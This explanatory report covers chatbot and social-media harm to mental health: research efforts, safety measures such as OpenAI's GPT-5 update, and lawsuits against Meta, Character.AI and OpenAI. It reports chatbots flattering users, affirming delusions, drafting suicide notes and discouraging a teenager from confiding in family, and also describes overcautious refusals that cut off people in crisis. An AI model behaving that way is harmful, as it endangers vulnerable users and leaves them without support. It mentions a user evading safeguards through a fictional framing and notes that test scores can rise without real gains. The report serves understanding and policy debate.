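In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models. In January 2026, a WHO workshop of more than 30 experts recommended that governments and companies treat the use of all generative AI tools as a public mental health concern, including tools that weren't designed for mental health.

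Researchers have also begun to organise. The philosopher and educator Zak Stein founded the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition, which launched in February 2026 with support from Prinstein, the University of North Carolina and several campaign groups, according to Fairplay (2026), one of those groups. The coalition collects anonymous accounts from adults who have noticed changes in themselves or someone they know after long use of a chatbot. Like those collected by the Human Line Project, these accounts may reveal new kinds of harm but can't show how common those harms are.

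The coalition had dropped "Harms" from its name by 19 and 20 October, when it held its first conference in North Carolina. Chatterjee (2026), in *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health*, reported for NPR that psychologists, lawyers, parents and advocacy groups attended. The organisers had expected more than 75 academics from 45 universities, according to SmarterArticles. Participants agreed on seven priorities for research:

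- mental illness, including crises and deaths
- thinking and learning
- relationships and attachment
- emotion and identity
- overreliance and dependence
- knowledge and information
- the development of children and adolescents

They also planned shared research facilities and a review of the evidence that they would keep up to date.

One of the conference's partners was the Future of Life Institute, which is best known for warning that advanced AI could threaten human survival. Its involvement suggests that some people who worry about that risk now also take harm to mental health seriously. Dalia Hashad, who works for the institute, told the conference, "We are in a public health emergency," but the existing evidence does not establish that. The trials have mostly found small effects or none, and nobody knows how often chatbots cause severe illness.

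The coalition describes its literature review as an effort to "bridge research and advocacy", and some of its supporters campaign for new restrictions on technology companies. This could help researchers reach lawmakers quickly, but it could also make them reluctant to publicise benefits and null results. Prinstein's survey of more than 2,000 pupils in one US state shows why quick access to lawmakers and full reporting both matter. More than half of the pupils already used chatbots, and two to four children in a typical classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. Some of those children may be losing friends because of chatbots, while others may have had no friends to begin with.

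## What can designers change, and does it work?

Recent chatbots write fewer dangerous replies to distressed users than the models of early 2025 did, in tests by both the companies and outsiders. It is unknown whether their users are any healthier. Several changes to feeds reduce the time people spend on them, but there is little evidence that these changes improve mental health. Some safeguards cause distress themselves, and some may lead users to leave.

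### Training a chatbot to flatter less

Developers can reduce sycophancy by giving users' approval less weight in training or by adding training examples in which a good reply disagrees with the user. In 2026, Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on new data about relationship advice. In Anthropic's own tests, the model showed half as much sycophancy as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationship advice, and less on other subjects too.

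Telling a chatbot to be honest is easier than retraining it, but the effect may not last. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) simulated deluded users and inserted an instruction to be honest at the fourth turn. The models challenged the delusions, then went back to affirming them within a few turns. They criticised the same claims correctly when given them outside the conversation. The tests were small and mostly used one model, but the result fits the real chat logs, in which a chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest influence on what it wrote next.

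OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on avoiding isolation and emotional reliance on the chatbot, according to *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*. Users and developers cannot override this "root-level" rule, but they can override the defaults that are also in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025).

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026. One is human agency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Another is care for the circumstances of the people a model affects. The model should also avoid telling people what they seem to want to hear, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

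The new Spec also warns against paternalism, which a model risks if it privately decides what someone "really" wants (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it, but the decision is theirs. By the same reasoning, it could encourage a lonely user to ring a friend but should not refuse to talk until they do. The Spec is evidence of what OpenAI wants rather than of how ChatGPT behaves, because OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect it.

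### OpenAI's before-and-after figures

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. To measure the change, OpenAI estimated how often replies to real users fell short of its guidelines, ran automated tests on deliberately difficult conversations, and asked clinicians to rate replies from the new model and from GPT-4o.

| Subject | Fall in poor replies to real users | Acceptable replies in automated tests | Fall in poor replies, rated by clinicians |
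|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 27% before, 92% after | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% before, 91% after | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% before, 97% after | 42% |

The first two sets of figures compare the update with the August version of GPT-5, while the clinicians' figures compare it with GPT-4o. The clinicians came from a network OpenAI set up. They agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71–77% of the time, and choosing at random between acceptable and unacceptable would produce 50% agreement.

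According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), language models graded the automated tests. These tests show the largest gains on two of the three subjects. On emotional reliance, poor replies fell by 94% in the automated tests, from 50% to 3%, compared with 42% in the clinicians' ratings. The different baselines and conversations may explain some of the gap. But OpenAI also used the same detailed guides to teach the model and to track its performance, and a model can learn to satisfy a guide without improving as much in clinicians' judgment. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong. If it chose them because the August model had failed on them, almost any new version would have looked better.

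OpenAI did not give the starting rates for the clinicians' ratings, so a 52% fall could mean that poor replies went from 40% to 19%, or from 4% to 2%.

Groups outside OpenAI also found improvements in GPT-5. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a comparison by Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford. They found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. Researchers at MIT found that GPT-5 did much better in simulated crises, though it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

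In 2026, OpenAI tried to fix the weakness in long conversations. A separate model now writes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of serious risk, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide or self-harm improved by 50% in the company's internal tests. When the signs of risk were spread over several conversations, the improvement was 39%. OpenAI again left out the starting rates and did not say whether the improvements were in percentage points.

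Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, ran the broadest outside test, simulating more than 50,000 conversations with dozens of models. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more lifelike. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. But most would still help with a farewell note or a story about suicide when the user's distress should have been obvious.

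### Routing, crisis lines and trusted contacts

Routing means sending a sensitive conversation to a different model from the one the user picked. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI announced that it would send conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying. OpenAI's tests had shown that such models follow safety guidelines more consistently. Routing only helps if the software detects the distress, and the user loses the model they chose when they may badly want it.

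Crisis referral also depends on detection. Anthropic uses automated systems that look for signs of suicidal thoughts in conversations with Claude, including when a user asks how to help someone else or writes fiction about suicide. Common Sense Media tested Claude with accounts posing as 13- to 17-year-olds, and its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that Claude offered crisis resources and held firm when testers pushed back or tried to change the subject.

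A chatbot can refer a user to help and still give harmful responses, which a test that checks only for a crisis line's phone number would miss. Transluce found that models increasingly combined helpful and harmful content, for example by urging the user to seek support and then supplying a suicide note. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis line to Adam Raine, the Californian teenager whose parents sued OpenAI, but also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions.

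Since May 2026, adult users of ChatGPT have been able to name one person as a trusted contact, who must accept the role. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small team of trained staff then reviews the case, aiming to do so in less than an hour. If they agree the risk is serious, the contact receives a brief message that mentions self-harm and encourages them to check in with the user. The message does not include any of the chat.

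ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature addresses a real gap, since many people who confide in a chatbot tell nobody else. But it only reaches people who sign up in advance, and someone determined to hide their distress probably won't. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) gives no figures on how many people use the feature or whether it has helped them.

### Break reminders and claims of feeling

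ChatGPT suggests a break during long sessions, and some laws now require similar reminders for minors. OpenAI's announcement of its reminders included no figures on whether people stop when they see one. Reminders can have the opposite of their intended effect. Bedtime messages on a Chinese video platform, for example, increased late-night use.

Reminders that the chatbot is not human could also hurt. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026 that they might deepen the distress of isolated people by pointing out that nobody is listening. Many users who grow attached to a chatbot already know it is software, so repeating this may not weaken their attachment. These are arguments rather than findings, but a trial could test them fairly easily.

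A developer can train a chatbot not to imply that it has feelings. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, wrote in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* that ChatGPT should be warm without seeming to have an inner life, so it should have no invented past, romantic interests or fear of death. Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) go further in *Tool or Companion?* and blame warmth and personality themselves for encouraging users to treat chatbots as social beings.

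The British trial of warmer and colder chatbots supports the concern about attachment but not the one about mental health. It varied warmth and claims to have feelings at the same time, so it can't show the effect of keeping the warmth and dropping the claims. The case for dropping them is stronger for users who already believe a chatbot is conscious, because each claim reinforces that belief.

### Protections for teenagers

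A company has to know which users are teenagers before it can treat them differently. ChatGPT began estimating users' ages in January 2026 from signals such as the hours they are active and how long they have had an account. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and the software correctly identifies 90% of them and 95% of adults. It would correctly restrict 90 teenagers, miss ten, and wrongly restrict 45 adults, a third of all restricted accounts. Those adults can prove their age, but they have to give the company or its contractor more personal information to do so.

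OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out principles for how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17. A setting that reduces sensitive content makes ChatGPT more cautious about subjects such as romantic role-play and dangerous viral challenges. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* explains that the setting does not let parents read conversations.

Parents who link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's can receive an alert when the software and its reviewers detect signs of acute distress. But the teenager has to agree to the link and can open another account. Chakarian reported in 2026 that ChatGPT's safeguards had failed to alert parents.

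In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November, and limit them to two hours a day until then. They could still make stories and videos. The company said that under-18s were less than a tenth of its users, so it had less to lose from the ban than a service used mainly by teenagers would.

A ban ends the harmful conversations on that service, but its effect on teenagers' health depends on what they do instead. Some may see more of their friends. Others may lie about their age or move to an app with weaker safeguards, which is one reason *Friend or Tool?*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls for shared safety standards across large and small companies.

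### When a safeguard causes harm

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users protested. Some complained of "losing a friend overnight", and one said the earlier version had helped them through some of the darkest periods of their life, according to The Star's *ChatGPT-5 hasn’t fully fixed its most concerning problem* (2025). OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers, then withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which at ChatGPT's size is several hundred thousand people.

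Users felt similar grief when Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023. De Freitas and colleagues found that users felt their companion had become someone else, and mourned the old one. Neither these users nor the GPT-4o protesters were a random sample, and online posts can't show how many people became ill. But the people most attached to a chatbot are likely to suffer most from both its flattery and its removal. The trial in which people gave up ChatGPT for two weeks offers little reassurance about removal, because most of them used it for work and they knew they would get it back. A company could reduce the shock by giving longer notice and changing a companion's behaviour gradually, though a gradual change would leave a dangerous model in use for longer.

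Chatbots can also be too cautious. One that answers any mention of suicide with a phone number and refuses to continue may leave someone alone in a crisis. For a 2024 paper in *npj Mental Health Research*, Siddals, Torous and Coxon interviewed 19 people who had used chatbots for their mental health. Most valued the chatbot as a safe place to talk, but some felt rejected when its safeguards interrupted them. Nobody knows how often this makes a crisis worse. OpenAI tries to avoid the problem by training ChatGPT to refuse only the unsafe part of a request and respond carefully to the rest. It also tested whether safety summaries made everyday chats worse and found no meaningful difference in users' preferences, but this is weak evidence about people in crisis.

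Nearly all of these safeguards require software to read private conversations. Safety summaries also store a judgement about the user, and they scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's tests, so some contain mistakes. A novelist's notes for a suicide scene, for example, could make the chatbot unduly cautious in a later chat. OpenAI says it keeps the summaries for a limited time and uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. Users who name a trusted contact have at least agreed in advance to let staff review such conversations.

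### Changing how feeds rank posts

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a set of proposals from researchers and former platform employees, treats a long comment or a survey answer as better evidence of what someone values than a click or passive scrolling. It recommends that platforms offer at least one feed designed for long-term value and make such a feed the default for minors. Under its proposals, a platform that knows too little about what benefits a minor should use a feed that is not personalised.

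A platform that ranks by survey answers asks a small share of users whether a post was worth their time, trains a model to predict the answer, and adds that prediction to the ranking formula. Cunningham and colleagues found evidence that this can make users more likely to keep coming back than ranking by engagement alone, but no comparable evidence that it improves their mental health.

Facebook's experience shows how a plausible ranking signal can go wrong. In 2018, the company gave comments and shares much more weight in its ranking, saying it wanted to improve people's well-being. But people also write long comments when they are furious, and Facebook's own researchers later warned that the change rewarded outrage, as *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021.

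User controls have a mixed record. In 2022 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's feedback buttons with 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension. Pressing "Not interested" prevented only about 11% of unwanted recommendations, while "Don't recommend channel" prevented about 43%. Cunningham and colleagues report that few people use such controls. Moehring and colleagues therefore want platforms to make controls easy to find and to follow the choices users make with them.

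Chronological feeds are easy to understand. In the 2020 experiment, which Guess and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023, they reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram but increased the amount of political and untrustworthy content people saw. On X, switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on life satisfaction. Moehring and colleagues object that chronological feeds reward spam, since an account that posts 40 times a day gets 40 places in the feed. They argue that designers have options other than today's algorithms and chronological order.

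### Autoplay, endless scroll and time limits

With autoplay off, viewing stops unless the user starts the next video. In a 2025 experiment with 76 American Netflix users, Schaffner and colleagues found that people watched less each day and in shorter sessions when autoplay was off. Participants disagreed about whether they wanted it off. Netflix episodes are much longer than TikTok videos, so the effect on short-video apps could be quite different.

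The evidence on endless scroll is less direct. In a 2023 paper in *PNAS*, Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen studied 280 people who used one sec, an app that makes them wait briefly before opening another app. The users gave up on opening the other app about 36% of the time. A pause at the end of a page might work similarly, but these users had installed one sec because they wanted to cut down, and one of the researchers had developed the app.

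Time limits seem to work much better when people choose them. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave about 2,000 American smartphone users an app for setting their own daily limits, and reported in 2022 that it reduced their use of social media and other tempting apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. When TikTok tested its tool for limiting teenagers' use, average use fell only from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents that NPR described in 2024. TikTok said the quotations from those documents were misleading and out of context.

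Spending less time on an app does not necessarily improve a user's health. Even leaving Facebook altogether improved well-being only slightly in the 2018 trial, so cutting use by 22 minutes a day would probably help the average person less. A small reduction could help more if it protects someone's sleep.

### The conflict with revenue

Companies can lose users by adopting healthier designs, at least at first. Users who tested candidates for the April 2025 GPT-4o update were more likely to return daily to the one that turned out to be too flattering, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. When OpenAI reversed the update, it went back to a March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. Going back further would have undone improvements in maths, science and coding.

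The safer GPT-5 then brought commercial trouble. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff in a memo that the new version wasn't connecting with users. The memo linked to a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That month Altman said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and the company has since let users choose a friendlier personality. OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it intends its models to benefit users, not to increase revenue or keep them on the site when that does them no good.

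Turley's fears may have been exaggerated. ChatGPT gained about 100 million weekly users between October 2025 and February 2026, so a less flattering chatbot can still grow. The change may still have slowed growth, because the product was improving in other ways and might have grown faster with a more flattering model.

Design changes meant to reduce harm lower engagement in some cases but not others. In 2020, Facebook tested a model that moved down posts users were likely to consider "bad for the world". The strongest version worked, but people opened Facebook less often, so the company adopted a weaker one, according to *The New York Times*. In another experiment, which Meta's data scientists described in 2022, Facebook sent some users fewer notifications. Their visits fell at first but recovered over about a year and ended up higher than before, and the users were more satisfied. The algorithms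 in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced political hostility without reducing engagement.

A company that ended the notification test after two weeks would have concluded the change was bad for business. Moehring and colleagues point out that platforms reward product teams for short-term gains in use. They want platforms to exempt a group of users from design changes for at least 12 months, publish the combined results and let an independent auditor check them. They also want platforms to disclose how they judge the teams that design their feeds. A year-long comparison could reveal harms that take months to appear, but only if the company measures sleep, mood or symptoms as well as visits.

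## What have courts decided about companies' responsibility?

Two American juries found against social media companies in March 2026, and Meta has since agreed to pay 29 states $17.1 billion. No jury has yet decided whether a chatbot company is liable for a user's illness or death. Character.AI settled the best-known case against it and later filed for bankruptcy. The suits against OpenAI are mostly at an early stage.

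### What a claimant has to prove

Many of these lawsuits rely on product liability law, which also covers dangerous ladders and cars. Under one test that California courts use, a product has a design defect if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits, considering whether a safer design was feasible. The maker can be liable for a defect even if it was careful, so a software company has a reason to argue that it doesn't sell a product. In 1991, a federal appeals court ruled that a publisher was not liable under product liability law to two people who became gravely ill after relying on its mushroom guide, because the ideas in a book are not a product. An app conveys information like a book but also operates like a machine, and judges have disagreed about which matters more.

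A claimant can also allege negligence, meaning the company failed to take reasonable care. This doesn't require the software to be a product, but the company must have owed the injured person a duty. One such duty is to warn of dangers that users would not recognise and that the company knew or should have known about. In a suit over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI denies that it had a duty to warn. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

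Finally, the claimant must show that the defect or carelessness probably caused the injury. In California, it need only have been a "substantial factor", meaning more than a trivial one, even if other causes contributed. Causation is harder to establish in suicide cases, because courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act and therefore not the defendant's responsibility. Families suing chatbot companies over a suicide must show that an exception to this rule applies.

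### Other people's posts and a chatbot's own words

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. If a user posts a video praising extreme dieting, a viewer who becomes ill generally can't sue Instagram for carrying it.

Judges disagree about whether Section 230 protects a company's decision to recommend a video. In 2024, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia let a mother sue TikTok for recommending a dangerous challenge to her 10-year-old daughter, who died attempting it. The judges considered the recommendation TikTok's own expression. In 2025, an appeals court in Richmond, Virginia, held that Section 230 did protect Facebook's ranking algorithm.

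A chatbot company has a weaker claim to this protection, because Section 230 does not cover anyone who helped create the information, even in part. ChatGPT's replies come from a model that OpenAI trained, not from another user, and OpenAI decided which kinds of reply to reward. OpenAI could still argue that the model draws on text other people wrote and responds to what the user typed.

A company can invoke the First Amendment if the words are its own. The amendment protects free speech and can prevent courts from awarding damages for it. Claimants therefore try to focus on features that express nothing, such as a missing age check.

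In 2023, social media companies asked two California judges to dismiss large groups of cases, and the judges differed on which claims could proceed. In state court in Los Angeles, Carolyn Kuhl rejected the product liability claims but allowed negligence claims about features such as endless scrolling. In federal court in Oakland, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers considered each feature separately. She allowed design claims about weak parental controls and age checks. But she ruled that Section 230 barred design claims about endless feeds and algorithms that promote addictive use, including the feature that researchers most suspect of doing harm.

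### The Los Angeles verdict

The first of the Los Angeles cases to reach a jury concerned a 20-year-old woman known in court papers as K.G.M. She started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. She said she became addicted to both and that this contributed to her anxiety, depression, poor body image and suicidal thoughts. TikTok and Snap, which she had also sued, settled before the trial.

The plaintiff's lawyers argued that Meta and YouTube had designed their products negligently and had failed to warn her. They pointed to autoplay, endless scrolling, notifications and filters that alter a person's face. Meta answered that her difficulties came from a troubled home life and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube said that it was a video service rather than social media and that she had spent little time on the features she complained about. Adam Mosseri,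 the head of Instagram, told jurors that "problematic use" was different from clinical addiction.

On 25 March 2026 the jury found both companies liable, Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported. The jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70%, and another $3 million to punish the companies. Jurors did not find Mark Zuckerberg's testimony credible, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*.

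The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict against Meta and YouTube, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

Kuhl told jurors not to hold the companies responsible for the content of the posts. That distinction is hard for the appeal court to apply, because endless scrolling keeps people awake only if the posts interest them. If the appeal judges decide that the posts caused the harm, Section 230 could defeat the claim. K.G.M. can reply that even a feed of ordinary videos can keep a child up until 3 a.m.

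### New Mexico, 29 states and the school districts

The largest sums have come from lawsuits by state governments, which usually don't have to prove that a company made any particular child ill. New Mexico accused Meta of misleading the public about how safe its apps were for children, including from sexual exploitation. On 24 March 2026, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties. State law allows up to $5,000 for each violation, so the total depends on the number of violations the jury counted, not the amount of illness they caused.

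A judge then considered whether Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as health. In August he ordered Meta to pay $567 million, mostly for treatment services for young people, according to the Associated Press's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

Later that month, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial against Meta in Gonzalez Rogers's court. They were the first of 29 states to try claims that Meta had broken their consumer protection laws (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*). The trial also covered all 29 states' allegation that Meta had illegally collected children's data. The jury was advisory, and the judge was to make the final decision.

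Meta settled with all 29 states before the end of August, and Gonzalez Rogers approved the $17.1 billion deal, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The size of the settlement is poor evidence that Instagram harms teenagers' mental health, because some of the money settles the privacy claims and a company may pay to avoid even a small chance of a ruinous judgment. *Meta Stares Down Trillion-Dollar Threat as Landmark Social Media Trial Begins* (Mekelburg, 2026) describes what Meta stood to lose.

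In the same federal proceeding, school districts are separately suing social media companies for counselling and other costs that they blame on pupils' compulsive use of the platforms. In 2024, Gonzalez Rogers allowed most of their negligence claims to continue. The states' settlement did not resolve whether the companies owe the districts anything. The districts face a harder task than the states because they must link their own costs to the design of the apps.

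### Meta's internal research

Court filings in the school districts' case, reported by Reuters in November 2025, described Project Mercury, a study Meta began in 2020 with the survey company Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project, and staff wrote internally that press coverage of the company had tainted the results. One employee worried that keeping quiet would look like tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. Meta says it ended the study because the method was flawed.

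Meta's objection has some merit, since participants who had read that Facebook was harmful might have expected to feel better without it. But the published deactivation trials, which share this weakness, also found a benefit, so the result was not unusual. The filings are stronger evidence of what Meta knew and what it chose not to pursue than of how much Facebook harms people.

K.G.M.'s lawyers also presented Project Myst, a study by Meta and the University of Chicago. It surveyed 1,000 teenagers and their parents and found that parental supervision had little association with whether teenagers could control their use. Teenagers who had been through stressful events had more trouble controlling it. The lawyers used the study to argue that parental controls were not enough. The finding about stressful events also somewhat supports the view that distressed teenagers are drawn to heavy use.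 This helps Meta on causation but makes it harder for the company to argue that nobody could have foreseen who was at risk.

The plaintiffs also obtained a chat in which an employee called Instagram a drug and staff "basically pushers". Jokes like this between colleagues can sway a jury, but they don't measure Instagram's effects on users.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that he had become romantically and sexually attached to one character and withdrawn from other people, and that Character.AI had released a dangerous product to children without adequate safeguards.

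Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the First Amendment protects what its characters write and users' right to receive it. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

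At this stage, a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and asks whether they would justify a trial, so Conway did not decide whether the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The case ended without a trial, a finding about the cause of Sewell's death or a final ruling on the First Amendment question.

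### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information that helped him plan his death and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also say that OpenAI weakened its safeguards and rushed its testing before releasing GPT-4o.

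OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that Adam had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT, that he looked for information elsewhere, and that ChatGPT directed him to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times. It also argues that he got around its safeguards by pretending to be writing about a character, that he broke its terms of use, and that Section 230 bars the claim. Both sides can support their case with accurate quotes from the chat log. The court will have to decide whether the referrals were a reasonable response if the chatbot also gave him harmful replies.

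In November 2025, seven more people or families sued OpenAI. Four of the suits concern people who died by suicide: Amaurie Lacey (17), Zane Shamblin (23), Joshua Enneking (26) and Joe Ceccanti (48). Three surviving users, Allan Brooks, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin, filed the other suits, which allege delusions and other psychological harm. All seven suits allege that ChatGPT's sycophancy, memory and humanlike manner made users dependent. OpenAI responded that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support.

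The suit over Suzanne Adams's death differs because Adams was not the user. In August 2025, her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself at their home in Connecticut. He believed she was spying on him and trying to poison him. ChatGPT had agreed with many of his suspicions and told him that his risk of delusion was "near zero". First County Bank, which manages Adams's estate, alleges that the chatbot built up his delusions and directed them at her. Soelberg had a history of alcohol problems and suicide attempts going back to 2018, so it will be hard to prove that the chatbot caused the killing. The bank must also show that OpenAI owed a duty to someone who was not using its product.

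Soelberg's estate has filed its own case in federal court over his suicide. OpenAI asked the judge to halt it because the state case covered similar ground. In April 2026 the judge refused, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not rule on whether OpenAI was at fault.

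In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy combined 12 state suits into one proceeding in San Francisco Superior Court, including the Raines' case, the seven from November and the bank's, and paused them until a new judge could take over (*Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI had supported the move, while Adam's father and the bank opposed it. By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers expected 50 or more, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). The litigation could last for years.

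State governments have also begun to sue OpenAI, using an approach that worked against Meta. Eight attorneys general filed suits on 14 October, after Florida filed one in June (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Their main charge is that OpenAI falsely claimed its products were safe, especially for children. A state could win on that charge by showing that OpenAI's claims were misleading, without proving what caused any one death.

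### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against a company, although states can usually continue to enforce their safety laws. Claimants can still pursue other defendants, such as Google, unless the court extends the pause to those defendants.

According to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of all claims. If the court agrees, the buyer will generally not have to pay people whom the chatbot harmed before the sale. Those people can claim a share of the sale money, but only after lenders with security over the assets and the bankruptcy lawyers have been paid. If $20 million remained and the company owed its ordinary creditors, including injured users, $100 million, each would receive 20 cents per dollar owed, unless insurance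 covered some claims. Any family still waiting for settlement money could also receive only part of it.

A buyer might want users' chats. On 14 October, a group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale had to deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). TechSpot reported in November that 42 attorneys general had objected to a sale of the chats. American bankruptcy law restricts sales of personal data that would violate the company's own privacy policy, but a court can approve such a sale after considering the effect on users.

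Character.AI announced in early December that a buyer had won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval. It said the service would continue and adult users' data would move with it, but the accounts and data of under-18s would not. A company that adult users had never heard of could therefore hold their conversations with characters about their suicidal thoughts or sex lives.

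### What lawsuits reveal and deter

Lawsuits can force companies to disclose evidence that researchers can't get. Project Mercury was unknown to the public until the school districts sued. Courts can also act quickly in an emergency. In April 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account blocked and give his chat logs to his ex-girlfriend's lawyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. She had said he was a danger to her. But disclosure also burdens families. OpenAI asked the Raines for footage of Adam's memorial services and a list of attendees. When a case settles early, as Garcia's did, much of the evidence may never become public.

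The threat of damages gives companies a reason to make their products safer, but its strength depends on the amount. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so its $4.2 million share of the Los Angeles award equaled about 11 minutes of revenue, and its settlement with the states equaled about a month's. Meta also faces thousands of similar claims, so the Los Angeles verdict matters mainly as a sign of what the others might cost. A small company such as Character.AI may be unable to pay for the harm it causes, which gives it less to fear from a large verdict and may leave its victims with little.

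Companies have changed their products after being sued. OpenAI announced plans for parental controls soon after the Raines filed their case, and Character.AI banned under-18s from open-ended chat a year after Garcia filed hers. Both companies were also under pressure from lawmakers and the press, so it's unclear how much the lawsuits contributed.

Liability could discourage safety research, because a company that studies harm creates documents that people suing it can use as evidence. The law partly counters this by holding companies responsible for dangers they should have known about, but proving what a company knew is easier than proving what it should have known. Fear of lawsuits could also lead companies to make chatbots refuse to discuss suicide at all.

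### One verdict and many users

A jury can reasonably conclude that Instagram harmed K.G.M. without knowing whether it harms teenagers on average. Jurors heard in detail about one person's life, but they had no comparison group. Lawyers also tend to bring the cases with the strongest evidence, so a series of wins wouldn't show how common the harm is.

The standard of proof differs too. A civil claimant wins if the claim is more likely true than not. If ten claimants each had a 60% chance of having been harmed by an app, a jury that judged the odds correctly would find for all ten, although on average four would be ill for other reasons.

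Courts can also miss harm that is real but widespread. Suppose good studies show how much an app multiplies the risk of an illness, a number called the relative risk. If nothing else is known about a particular patient, the probability that the app caused the illness is roughly:

probability = (relative risk − 1) / relative risk

| Relative risk | Probability that the app caused one patient's illness |
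|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |

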